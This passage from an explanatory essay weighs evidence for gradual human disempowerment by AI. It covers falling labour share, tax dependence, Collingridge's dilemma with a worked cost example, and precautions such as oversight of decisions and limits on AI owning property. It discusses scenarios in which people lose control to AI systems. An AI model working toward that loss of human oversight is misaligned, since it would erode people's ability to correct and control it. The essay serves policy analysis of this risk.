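Labour's share of income has been falling in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. (The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give is for the whole economy, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) But the fall is weak evidence about AI's effect. The share was about 63% in 2000, and roughly two-thirds of the fall since then had happened by 2016, when companies had hardly any AI that could replace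 office workers. Economists also blame foreign competition and the growing power of large companies, and they disagree about how to count the income of the self-employed. At its average pace since 2000, labour's share would take about another 150 years to reach zero, so the forecast of disempowerment depends on a much faster fall.

Government revenue still depends heavily on people who work. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of American federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and taxes on company profits about a tenth. Individual income tax also covers dividends and other gains from property, so these figures overstate the contribution of wages. A large shift towards taxes on profits would fit the forecast, but Congress could produce the same shift by changing tax rates.

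Rising wages could be falsely reassuring until just before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified projection in which wages rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them. While a few tasks still need people, those tasks limit how much the economy can produce, so the people who can do them become more valuable. Once too few such tasks are left, everyone competes for them and pay falls.

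Other signs could stay normal even as people lost control. An official might keep the same job and salary while approving whatever an AI system recommended. To detect this, someone would have to record how often officials overrule the system and whether anything changes when they do. Such records would be better evidence than labour's share of income, but far fewer people collect them.

### Waiting to see

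If the signs are still unclear, governments might prefer to wait. But as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), people can easily change a technology early on, when they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood how cars would affect cities, they had already built cities that depended on cars. Governments largely escaped this dilemma with CFCs because chemists could predict the harm early and manufacturers could find substitutes.

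Collingridge's dilemma doesn't always favour acting early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will lead to a slow decline, which would cost 100 units of whatever we care about. Restricting AI now prevents the decline but costs 8 units, even if AI would have turned out to be harmless. Waiting costs nothing at first. If a decline begins, people pay 20 units to try to stop it and succeed with probability q. The average cost of waiting is then

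0.1 × (20 + 100 × (1 − q))

If q is 90%, the expected loss from waiting is 3 units, and waiting is clearly better. If q is 30%, the expected loss is 9 units, and early restriction is slightly better. Someone should therefore wait if they expect the signs to be obvious and the remedies easy, but not if they expect Christiano's whimper. The timing of the harm also matters. Waiting ten years would add little risk if the danger is spread over many centuries, as the sceptical forecasters thought, but much more if most of it falls before 2100.

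Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct. In the example, suppose a precaution that costs 2 units raises q from 30% to 80%. The average total cost is then 6 units, which is lower than for either restricting AI now or simply waiting. Such a precaution might be keeping enough trained people to run hospitals and power grids without AI, or forbidding AI systems to own property. Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on what AI systems can own, along with human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue. They expect such rules to be stopgaps, because companies would have growing reasons to evade them and some countries might not adopt them.

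How long these precautions would have to last depends on how fast AI spreads. At the slower of the two adoption speeds used earlier for automation, AI would take about eleven years to go from a tenth to half of its ceiling. At the faster speed, it would take just over two. A legislature that needs five years to notice a problem, agree on a law and enforce it would have time only at the slower speed. It might also get no useful warning. Christiano pointed out that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one before they face a failure too large to reverse.
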